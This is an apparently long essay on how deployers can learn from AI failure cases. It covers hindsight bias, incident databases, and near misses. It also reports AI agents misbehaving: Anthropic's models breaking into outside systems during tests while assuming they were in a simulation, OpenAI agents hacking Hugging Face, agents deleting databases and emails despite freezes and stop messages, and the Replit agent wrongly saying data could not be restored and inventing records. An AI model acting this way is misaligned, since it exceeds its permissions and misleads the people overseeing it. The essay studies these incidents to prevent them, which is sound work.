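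When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, one was unsure and seven said no, though those seven still showed the bias.

In a later experiment, people judged decisions about simple gambles, in which nobody could have known more than the stated odds. Their ratings were affected even by the outcome of a gamble the decision-maker had turned down. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave a man who chose a certain $200 an average of 15.1 if the gamble he turned down would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won. A manager who blocks an AI project might likewise look wise or timid depending on how a competitor's project turns out.

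In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large difference (d = 1.10). Unlike the students in 1988, most of them thought that outcomes should count, but the 44 who thought outcomes should not count still rated the decision higher after a success. However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems.

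The experiment closest to a professional failure review is *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). The researchers took 21 cases in which a patient was injured under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose, whether the care had been appropriate.

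The severity of the injury affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The raters were experts judging their own specialty, so expertise evidently does not remove the problem. Unlike the readers of the heart case, the anaesthetists were not told the risk. Some may have taken a permanent injury as a sign that the danger had been greater, which would be hindsight bias, or simply judged the care by its result.

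### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices or their account information for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what the Financial Times and CNBC reported from internal documents. A document for a 10 March meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

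Futurism, citing the same reporting, reports that a briefing note also listed new uses of generative AI without established safeguards as a contributing factor. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon published a rebuttal on 11 March, according to Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). It said that the week's outages were unrelated to one another, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error have a wider impact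 than it should have.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is arguably AI-assisted even if a person writes every line of code. Amazon's statement also covers one week, while the internal document described a pattern over several months. The accounts do conflict directly over what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements.

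It is hard to know how much weight to give each account. Amazon sells AI services, so it has an obvious interest in playing down AI's role. But the deleted reference could have been an early guess that turned out to be wrong. A teacher who writes a case about the outages has to choose a cause or leave the question open, and that choice determines what participants learn.

| Cause named in the case | What participants would learn to do |
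|---|---|
| AI wrote bad code | Review and test AI-written code more strictly |
| An engineer followed inaccurate AI advice | Keep internal pages up to date, and make AI tools show the source and date of their advice |
| One error could affect too much of the site | Release changes gradually and make them easy to reverse |

If Amazon's account is right, stricter review of AI-written code would not have prevented the incident that involved AI, because there was no such code to review. Gradual release could have limited the damage whichever account is right, but it is the least memorable of the three lessons and has the least to do with AI.

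### How a review could spoil the lesson

Suppose a group of deployers reviews the incident and accepts Amazon's account. Once they know about the wiki, the age of the page looks like an obvious warning. In Fischhoff's experiment, students read that British officers had learned caution only after heavy setbacks. Those who thought the British had won the war rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among those who read no ending. For the engineer at Amazon, the page may have been one of dozens that looked equally trustworthy.

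The discussion then leaves out the engineer's reasons for trusting the advice, which might have been that the tool had been right the last fifty times or that the page was the official one. Fischhoff's data support this step less well than the previous one. Students who believed the British had won did rate the Gurkhas' bravery and the suitable terrain as less relevant (4.61) than students given no ending did (5.50). But students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated these advantages even lower (4.11). Knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important, but it does not always make people overlook the facts that favored a different outcome.

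Reviewers who consider fewer facts can easily settle on one cause. Fischhoff compares reasoning backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost. Groups that start from a failure and keep asking "why?" are reasoning backwards in this way. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary on the outages, argues that the core problem is that AI agents predict without understanding. That may be a real weakness, but a human colleague who had read the same outdated page could have given the same bad advice. The commentary's suggestion that agents should cite up-to-date sources fits the incident better than its diagnosis. People who have just studied the Air Canada chatbot might make a different mistake and settle on the outdated page because they have seen one before.

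Finally, participants leave convinced that they would have checked the page's date. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) calls this a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. If the outage seems predictable in retrospect, they have no reason to change how they look for the next one. They may conclude only that Amazon's engineer was careless, as doctors in traditional hospital conferences tended to conclude about one another.

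Hindsight bias can distort a review before the group meets. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias, reports that writers' bias shows up in their accounts of events, and that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's bias. A case writer who knows the ending will naturally mention the wiki page involved in the failure and leave out the forty other pages the tool used that day.

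### Why knowing the outcome is still useful

Deployers probably learn best when they know what went wrong. The outcome is evidence about which warning signs matter, and someone who ignored it could not learn from failures at all.

Fischhoff and Baron and Hershey all accept that an outcome can be informative. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge should raise their estimated chance in the next such war. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone drawing from a deck of cards learns about the odds of drawing red only if they don't already know how many cards are red, as they would with an ordinary deck. They add that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. An outside reader of the Amazon case is in that position.

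Deployers mostly don't know how likely a failure is, so outcomes should change their estimates. But a single outcome justifies only a small change, while a well-told failure can produce a large one. Deployers also need to know how often similar decisions end without a failure. Suppose a company's engineers make 10,000 changes in a quarter, and 400 of these follow AI advice taken from an outdated page. Four changes cause outages, including three of the 400, so the other 397 changes that followed the outdated advice cause none.

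An engineer who expected no trouble from a change that relied on an outdated page was being reasonable, because 397 of the 400 such changes went well. A group reviewing the outages might still wonder how anyone could have missed the warning sign, since it would find an outdated page behind three of the four. The sign is useful, because the risk of an outage was 72 times higher with an outdated page (3 in 400) than without one (1 in 9,600). If checking the page's date reliably prevented these outages, the company would need about 133 checks to avoid each one, which is well worthwhile if a check takes a minute.

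The group would have needed the 397 successes as well as the four outages to work this out. A convincing explanation doesn't show that a warning sign was informative either, since Fischhoff's students changed their view of the facts to fit even victories that never took place.

### Ways to reduce the biases

Asking people to disregard the outcome does not work well, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed. Four of Baron and Hershey's students said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had.

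Withholding the outcome is more dependable, because people cannot be influenced by an ending they do not know. The uninformed groups in Fischhoff's experiments in effect demonstrate this. But participants in a course on AI failures will guess that something goes wrong, and a writer who knows the ending may give it away through the choice of facts. Using documents from before the event would help. For the Amazon incident, these might be the engineer's question, the tool's answer and the wiki page, if the company would release them. Participants also have to learn the outcome eventually, or they get no feedback.

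Another remedy is to ask people how things could have turned out differently. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that the results of scientific studies seemed more predictable to people who already knew them, and that this bias was smaller when people had to consider how the opposite result could have happened. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of the bias with 608 people (d = 0.40), but it did not test the remedy. Hal Arkes and colleagues reported in 1988 that neuropsychologists judging a case showed less hindsight bias if they first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis.

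Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked some people for two ways an event could have ended differently and others for ten. People who struggled to think of ten seemed to conclude that the actual outcome had been inevitable. A facilitator should probably ask for only two reasons why the Amazon engineer's change might have gone smoothly.

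Considering the decision-maker's reasoning before judging the result may reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Ovul Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers drew attention to the decision-makers' intentions. Participants in the review could write down what the engineer was trying to do, and why the tool's advice would have seemed sound, before they discuss whether following it was a mistake.

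The evidence for including decisions that ended well in a review is mostly indirect. Baron and Hershey's students saw both endings of the same decisions and gave the two versions identical ratings in 46% of the pairs. For the physician's heart operation, ratings differed by 0.90 points between success and failure, compared with 1.36 in the replication, where each person saw only one ending. Seeing both endings may have reduced the bias. However, many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which doesn't show better judgment, and the two studies recruited different kinds of people.

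The 397 uneventful changes in the hypothetical company are a stronger reason to include successes. An organiser can also use invented successes to measure a group's outcome bias, as Caplan and colleagues did. Half of the participants would read that the engineer's change caused an outage, the other half would read that it went smoothly, and everyone would rate the decision to follow the advice. If the organiser then told them which ending was real, a large gap between the two halves' ratings would show participants their own bias more convincingly than a lecture would.

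Recording predictions before revealing the outcome addresses the distorted memories that Fischhoff and Beyth found. A participant who wrote that a change had a 5% chance of causing an outage cannot later claim to have expected the outage. The written prediction does not stop the participant from thinking that the engineer should have known, and it is only useful if somebody looks at it again. A wrong prediction on a single case also proves little, since an event with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty. But predictions on thirty or forty cases, including both failures and successes, would show whether a participant can tell the two apart, which a discussion held after the outcome is known cannot show.

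## Which AI failures become cases and how long they stay informative

Few deployers have thirty or forty well-documented failures of their own, so an organiser who wants that many cases usually has to look elsewhere. Public collections list thousands of AI incidents, but the failures that people notice and report differ from the ones they don't. The model involved may also be out of use by the time a class discusses the case.

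### Collections built from press reports

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) both rely mainly on news reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first held 1,505 records and the second 2,249 on 17 June 2026. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards for policymakers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity, but it takes all of them from the AI Incident Database, so it helps readers search that collection but adds no cases. A language model assigns the categories, and the project has not yet validated them systematically.

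The two main collections overlap little. Wang and colleagues looked at incidents with the word "agent" in their titles and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both. If the collections found their incidents independently, we can estimate the total from this overlap, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. AIAAIC had 6 of the other collection's 16, or 37.5%. If it also had 37.5% of all such incidents, its 20 would imply a total of about 53, while the two collections together list 30.

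These numbers are too small to give more than a rough estimate. Editors who read the same newspapers tend to find the same incidents, which makes the estimate too low. Some incidents may also be in both collections but have "agent" in only one of the titles, which would make it too high. The estimate covers only failures that a news outlet might report.

The AI Incident Database was modeled on aviation, where specialists examine the flight data after a crash and write up the technical and human causes. The database had no investigators, so it started from press articles. McGregor (2020) observes in its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, that the incidents with the most reports are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both.

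Press articles seldom explain why a system failed. The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the developers and deployers involved, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began. Wang and colleagues list other facts that neither main collection records: how much the system could do on its own, how many actions it had taken since a person last stepped in, whether anyone had to approve the harmful step, and whether the result could be undone. Deployers decide most of these things, but an organiser will often have to look for them in the original articles and may not find them.

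Many entries are also not the kind of failure a course on foresight needs. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database featured a former police officer in California who had reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The reader presumably worked as intended, and the officer misused it. Deepfake scams, another common kind of entry, also involve misuse. Such cases do not help a benefits office judge where its own chatbot will go wrong, though they may matter a great deal to the public.

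Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. The paper raises the question of whether that is one incident or one for each family, and when it began and ended. The same problem arises when a popular chatbot makes the same mistake with thousands of people. The number of entries for a kind of failure is therefore a poor measure of how many people it has affected.

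### Investigated accounts

A few AI failures get a proper investigation. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk, many of them organisational, because transport authorities had investigated the crash and published their findings. No such authority investigates most AI incidents, so the developer decides whether outsiders get any information about them.

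In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside account of what the agents had done, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. However, OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the days before and after comes from OpenAI itself.

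Even an organisation that holds every record can miss serious incidents when it first searches for them. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in records that this search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

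Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded, partly by rerunning a model from a chosen point in the record with edited evidence, that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. For the model involved in the most worrying incident, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous.

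A teacher who wrote this case in August would have described the model incorrectly. But the practical lesson, to cut a test off from the internet and check that the isolation works, was sound in both versions. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Accounts based on investigations are much better evidence about causes than press articles. But investigators choose severe incidents, and these two accounts concern developers' own tests, in which Anthropic's models ran without the usual safeguards. A deployer could study them for a whole course and learn little about everyday failures, such as those involving refund rules.

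### Dramatic failures and quiet errors

Uneven reporting can strongly distort a collection of failure cases. Suppose 1,000 AI failures occur in a year. Of these, 900 are quiet errors, such as a wrong date in a summary, and people report 1% of them. The other 100 are dramatic, such as a deleted database, and people report 30%. The collection would then contain 9 quiet errors and 30 dramatic failures, even though 90% of all the failures were quiet.

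| | Failures | Share reported | Cases in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet errors | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Dramatic failures | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.9% | 39 |

Dramatic failures are 10% of all failures but 30 of the 39 cases, or 77%. Dividing the number of cases of each kind by its reporting rate would correct this distortion, but nobody knows the two rates, and they change. If journalists lost interest in dramatic failures such as deleted databases and reported half as many, the dramatic share would fall to 15 of 24 cases, or 63%, without any change in how AI systems fail.

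Real data show a similar mismatch. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They found 6,623 descriptions of failures and sorted them into 23 types. They then asked 73 experienced users whether they had encountered these types of failure, with 14 to 17 users judging a description of each type.

| Type of failure | Share of failures described on Reddit | Users who had experienced it |
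|---|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Getting round security controls | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Reddit users described exposure of private information nearly twice as often as flattery, although far fewer people had experienced it. Across all 23 types of failure, how often people posted about a failure was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). The true correlation could be somewhat higher, because so few people judged each type, but it is unlikely to be high.

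People's memory of failures is selective in the same way. Mittal and colleagues began their survey by asking people to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Together, the answers covered 14 of the 23 types, and nobody mentioned flattery. An organiser who asks staff for their worst AI story will therefore also get a distorted sample. Showing staff a list of failure types and asking which ones they have seen would probably produce a more varied set.

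Errors that are hard to notice can be serious. The users tended to rate a type of failure as more severe if they thought it would be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61). These ratings are opinions, partly from people who had never experienced the failure, and a failure may sound worse just because it is hidden. But if the ratings are roughly right, some of the failures that deployers most need to foresee are among the least likely to end up in a collection of cases.

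### Why failures alone cannot reveal causes

Even a complete list of failures would not show what caused them. Suppose an organiser reads 50 accounts of failed deployments and finds that in 40 of them, or 80%, nobody had signed off on the system's output. Suppose also that another 950 deployments went well, and 80% of those had no sign-off either. Deployments without sign-off would then have failed no more often than those with it, although the 50 failures alone would look like a strong lesson about human sign-off.

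| | Failed | Went well | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human sign-off | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Human sign-off | 10 | 190 | 5% |

The failure rate is 5% in both rows, so the absence of sign-off predicts nothing. The result would be very different if only 40% of the successful deployments had lacked it:

| | Failed | Went well | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human sign-off | 40 | 380 | 9.5% |
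| Human sign-off | 10 | 570 | 1.7% |

In the second table, deployments without sign-off fail more than five times as often as those with it. The 50 failures are the same in both tables, so the organiser could not work out which table is true by studying the failures alone. Even the second table would not prove that sign-off prevents failures, because organisations that require it may also be more careful in many other ways.

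Jerker Denrell described the opposite problem in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn from companies they can observe, which excludes those that took a risk and collapsed. A practice that ruins half the companies that try it and makes the others rich will therefore look excellent.

Incident collections leave out deployments that went well. If half of the companies that let an agent issue refunds without approval save a lot of money and the other half lose some, an incident database will list the losses and vendors' customer stories will describe the savings. A manager who reads only one of these sources will badly misjudge the odds. Reading both is better, but hardly anyone writes about deployments in which little happened, which are probably the majority.

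A deployer can fill this gap more easily than a public database can, because it knows about its own successful uses and can look up whether each had sign-off. Comparing ten of its own failures with forty of its own successes may therefore teach it more about causes than reading a thousand press reports.

### Near misses

Organisations with few serious failures can also study near misses, which are usually much more common. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz recommended this in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), along with examining each event from several points of view and imagining how it could have gone differently.

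But near misses are hard to interpret. March, Sproull and Tamuz give the example of a pilot who narrowly avoids a collision. One could conclude that flying is dangerous, because the planes nearly collided, or that it is safe, because the pilot avoided the collision.

People seem to prefer to read a near miss as reassuring. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of whom worked at NASA, judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching a spacecraft. In one version the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and lower when the same flaw destroyed the craft. This is a form of outcome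 bias, and it suggests that people learn caution from a near miss only if somebody points out the luck.

Rerunning an incident can show how much its outcome depended on luck. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model eventually recognised that the systems it was attacking were real, and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it carried on with the attack in most of the runs. After an agent catches its own mistake, a deployer can likewise repeat the task twenty times and count how often the agent catches it again.

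The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, and Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. But most near misses are probably never reported outside the organisation. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and other companies had recorded tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the company. If that is correct, companies' internal records contain many times more incidents than the public collections.

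### Doubtful cases

Some well-known cases may never have happened. Teachers of AI often tell a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network seemed to work well, but then somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, so it had learned to recognise the weather. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told a version in 1992. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many others and found no first-hand account of the project. The versions disagree about basic details, such as whose army it was and what the network had learned.

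The tank story describes a real danger. John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital an image came from, and that it did worse on images from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. Their study makes a better case than the tank legend because a structured review depends on knowing what the testers checked and how they found the error, and participants can't learn that from a legend.

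A vendor's account of a rebooking failure at Air Canada in January 2026 also calls for caution, because a company that sells AI products or services benefits if a failure sounds both serious and preventable. Participants who know about the airline's chatbot may also find a second story about the same airline easy to believe. The chatbot case rests on a tribunal's ruling, with dates, sums of money and messages between the parties. Before teaching the rebooking story as fact, an organiser should look for comparable evidence, such as a statement from the airline, a regulator's finding or a passenger's correspondence. Without such evidence, the story could still serve as an exercise if the organiser tells participants that the events are unconfirmed.

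Some database records do not describe an agent failure. When Wang and colleagues screened 950 candidate records about agents against the original reports, they excluded 135 because the subject was not an agent and 52 because no failure or harm had occurred. Those entries may still belong in the collections, which have broader aims, but an organiser who relied on titles and summaries could easily mistake one for a failure and teach it as such.

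An AI system's own explanation is also weak evidence. After a coding agent deleted a company's production database in 2025, it wrote that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The statement makes the case vivid, and the deletion is well documented. But a language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer, which may not describe what caused the action. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made overly strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they had written. A case writer should include an agent's explanation as part of the story but look for the cause in the logs.

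### What survives a change of model

Some lessons expire when the developer releases a new model. Lessons about which subjects GPT-3.5-turbo was weak in are the clearest example. Lessons that depend mainly on how the deployer set up the system are more likely to last.

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, taken from the two main collections, and sorted them into 12 types of failure. They also recorded whether a person took part in each step (453 incidents) or the system worked largely on its own (242). All 12 types occurred in both groups, but in different forms. For instance, an undetected error in the first group might be an invented reference in a consultant's report, while one in the second might be a reversed access rule that an agent copied into more than 170 applications.

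Failures involving excess permissions recur across products and companies. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Another agent, working on a routine task, used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion, and the agent erased a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. A better model might have avoided both mistakes, but tighter permissions would have limited the damage from any model.

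The Air Canada failure has recurred too. In 2025, more than two years after Jake Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, an AI support agent at Cursor, a company that makes coding software, told customers that a login problem was due to a policy allowing only one device. Cursor had no such policy. Someone who had studied the airline's case could reasonably have asked Cursor who was checking the agent's answers against the company's actual policies.

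There are two reasons to be cautious about these recurring types. Wang and colleagues derived their categories mostly from incidents in which people took part in each step, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain why the other incidents needed no new categories. Broad categories like the eight types of chatbot failure that Potts and Sudhof found may also last partly because they are little help in predicting where a system will fail.

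More specific patterns do shift. In the Reddit posts, the share of failures in which an agent ignored instructions or departed from a plan fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, while the share in which it wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks, which created new ways to fail. Shares add up to 100%, so a fall in one does not prove that the failure became rarer in absolute terms. Still, a course designed around ignored instructions in early 2025 would have given too little attention to wasted resources a year later.

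Testing newer models on a simulated version of an incident can show whether the case is still informative. Anthropic did this with its most worrying incident. The original model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer ones did so in about 30%. The case had become less typical but was far from obsolete. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

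A deployer can divide the lessons of a case according to what would make them out of date:

| Lesson | Out of date when | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| This model misstates refund rules | The model or its instructions change | Put the same questions to the new version |
| The agent could delete the backups | Its permissions change | Read the current list of permissions |
| Nobody compared the chatbot's answers with the policy page | Somebody takes on the job | Ask who last did it, and when |

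The last two checks require no knowledge of the model. A written case should therefore give the date and the model's name and version, so that readers know which of the case's claims to retest.

### Teams of agents

Older cases are least helpful where organisations have changed how they use AI. Most published incidents involve one system and the people around it, but deployers increasingly divide a task among several agents. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out failures that happen entirely among agents.

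*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

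With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, software built by a team of agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than software built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for the two weaker ones. On a different task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another task.

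The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one module, and agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole system was safe. When they did see a problem outside their own module, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent, an option a single agent didn't have.

Usual remedies such as having agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably fix the problem, yet a participant who has studied ten cases of missing checks might still recommend mutual review. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the responsibility and authority to make the whole system meet them.

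These results come from simulated projects that used one company's models and goals designed to conflict, so real teams may do better or worse. Psychologists have studied the same failure in bystanders at emergencies, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. A deployer planning a team of agents may learn more from a case about a human organisation in which everyone assumed somebody else was checking than from an older case about a chatbot.

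### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

No set of cases covers every type of failure, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how much is missing. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably more to find.

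A benefits office could apply this to its chatbot. If it checks a random sample of 500 conversations and five types of failure each appear exactly once, the chance that the next conversation will contain a new type is about 5/500, or 1%. The estimate becomes less trustworthy if the office recalculates it every day and stops as soon as it is low enough, because each recalculation is another chance to get a low number by luck.

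Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method that allows repeated looks. It works like a bet. Someone claims that the chance of a new failure type is still at least u, and a gambler bets against the claim. After each session, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (u − x)

where x is 1 if the session contains a new type of failure and 0 if it does not, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet.

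With u at 10% and λ at 1, each session without a new type multiplies the money by 1.1, and each new type multiplies it by 0.1. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach that level, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type is below 10%. A run of 32 sessions without a new type is enough, since 1.1³² is about 21. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that early discoveries do not delay the result for long.

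Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified failures and a program had grouped them into 538 types. At first, when every failure was new, about 15% of sessions would have revealed a new type. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this figure had fallen below 10%. Even then, a large share of the failures were still of new types.

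That sounds more discouraging than the finding that 12 types covered 695 incidents. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had left out, they found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing types. The difference lies largely in how finely the researchers divided failures. A deployer should choose types that call for different precautions, so that a new type means a failure its present precautions would not stop.

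The method needs a representative sample of sessions, or one whose differences from real use are known, so it does not work on a collection built from press reports. A new model or a new group of users changes the odds, and the count has to start again. The method also treats all failures alike, whether an agent misspells a name or deletes the backups. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000, and the deployer cannot use the method to estimate how much damage it would do.

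## Running and testing a failure review for deployers

Within eight months of each other, two AI agents deleted data after their users had told them not to act without permission. One was a coding agent with access to a company's database, and the other was a personal assistant sorting a researcher's email. The incidents look different but may share a cause, so they suit a session where participants compare cases. The published accounts disagree on several points, so whoever writes up the cases will first need to establish what happened.

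### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs who sell software by subscription. In July 2025 he tried to build an app for it with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes his posts about the attempt. On 17 July he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". The next day he reported that its agent had deleted his production database, which held the live data.

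The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze on code changes, but only in his messages to the agent, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent could also write directly to the live data, because the app used one database for both development and real use. Lemkin's team had not realised this. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran the commands that destroyed the data.

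The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but by 19 July he had found that he could. The Stack points out that Replit had already explained in its quick-start documentation that a rollback covered database changes. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze.

Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters, an often repeated detail, may have been about invented data rather than the freeze. SaaStr lists them among the instructions that the agent ignored during the freeze, but The Register reports his remark about them next to his complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

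### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer and took instructions through a messaging app. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts of 23 February 2026. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting emails anyway. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent it four messages, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

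Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software replaces older messages with a summary when a session gets too long for the language model to take in. She believed the summary had left out her instruction. This is plausible, since *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) illustrates the same failure, in which compaction drops the instruction "Don't act until I tell you to" and an agent deletes ten emails without approval. But Yue was not completely sure. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one.

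The amount of damage is also uncertain. Windows Central and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both report hundreds of deleted emails, but AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes only an attempt to delete them. A note in one of the agent's commands refers to putting emails in the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

Her messages probably failed because the software did not recognise them as commands to stop. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" as new messages that halt the agent. The notes do not mention Yue, but both phrases match what she wrote.

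### Testing for a shared cause

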